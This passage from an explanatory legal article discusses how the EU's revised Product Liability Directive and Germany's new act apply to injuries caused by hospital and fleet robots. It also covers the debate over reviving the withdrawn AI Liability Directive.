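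Under Article 13 of the Directive, a third party's contribution to an accident doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. If a European court had found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the victims full compensation and could then have tried to recover some of it from the driver. The Directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, so the total could still have been much smaller. The Florida approach is easier to defend as fair between companies, but the victim bears the loss when one of them is bankrupt.

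### Where the rules run out

Suppose the visitor had instead been hurt when a courier firm's robot ran into the hospital's own cleaning robot. The two share no software and nobody arranged them to work as a whole, so they are not an assembly with a manufacturer who is liable for it. A court could still expect a robot in a public building to cope with other robots, just as it must with beds and trolleys. But it is unclear whether two robots that only share a corridor are "used together" under Article 7. If both behaved reasonably, she would probably have to show that someone was negligent, perhaps the hospital for letting both in without any traffic rules.

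Claims are also difficult when harm occurs without a clear defect. In the earlier example, a deadlock delayed medicine by four hours. A patient whose condition worsened would have suffered an injury, but she would need to persuade a court that a robot standing still lacked the safety people can expect. Her best argument might be that the coordination layer should have raised an alarm.

Under Article 11, a company can also escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge was too limited to reveal the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. Emergent behaviour seems a likely basis for it. However, Eversheds Sutherland describes the legal test as objective, and ordinary overnight simulations at Tampines revealed deadlocks before the robots went into service, so a company that skipped such simulations would have a weak case.

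Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, so the hospital can't use it to recover the cost of cancelled operations and has to rely on its contracts. The Directive also excludes damage to property used exclusively for work, whoever owns it. The passengers stuck in Wuhan's robotaxis for nearly two hours would have had no claim under these rules for the lost time, though they might have had one for medically recognised psychological harm.

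Updates by several companies may cause the most disputes. Suppose the linen robot's maker softens its braking to stop loads from shifting, and the software company then shortens the gaps between robots. Each update is safe with the other company's old version, but together they cause a collision. A company can normally argue that a defect arose only after it sold the product, but Article 11(2) removes that defence if the defect comes from an update under the company's control. A court still has to decide which product was defective, and neither law requires a particular company to test the combination. Matheson advises businesses to establish who can change each safety-critical digital element, who reviews its performance and who decides when to act. For a mixed fleet, the contract should also specify who may delay another company's update.

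### Arguments over the German act

Industry and consumer groups disagreed mainly about evidence. At a hearing in April 2026, Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce said that the government's bill went further than EU law required and did too little to protect trade secrets. He warned that products would become more expensive and Germany less attractive to business. Felix Methmann of the consumer federation vzbv wanted injured people to have a right to information before they sued. The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little practical need for this. He expected the prospect of a court order to lead companies to disclose evidence early, if only to discourage hopeless claims (Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet*, 2026).

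The final act made concessions to both sides. It added an expert review to protect trade secrets, and it lets courts order disclosure from suppliers and software companies that are not being sued. This helps when several companies hold parts of one record. But these companies can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and if they refuse, the court does not presume a defect. The visitor's lawyer therefore still has a good reason to sue the fleet software company as well as the robots' makers.

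Methmann also wanted lawmakers to set up a compensation fund, without state money, if future cases showed a need for one. A fund that fleet operators paid into could help people hurt by robots that have no common integrator, because they wouldn't have to prove which product was defective. It would have to charge careless operators more, or operators would have less reason to prevent accidents.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

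In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases in which somebody was at fault. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. This could have filled some of the remaining gaps, for example if a hospital had carelessly used a robot with learning software and the robot wasn't defective. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

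In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about bringing back the AI Liability Directive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer is liable. Her comparison supports the revised Product Liability Directive, which already treats software this way, better than it supports a second law about fault.

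Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on simplifying the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. This reply is weak for robots because the Act mainly regulates how companies develop and use AI and doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation. The simplification also took machinery out of the Act's directly applicable rules for high-risk AI. According to Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the Machinery Regulation.
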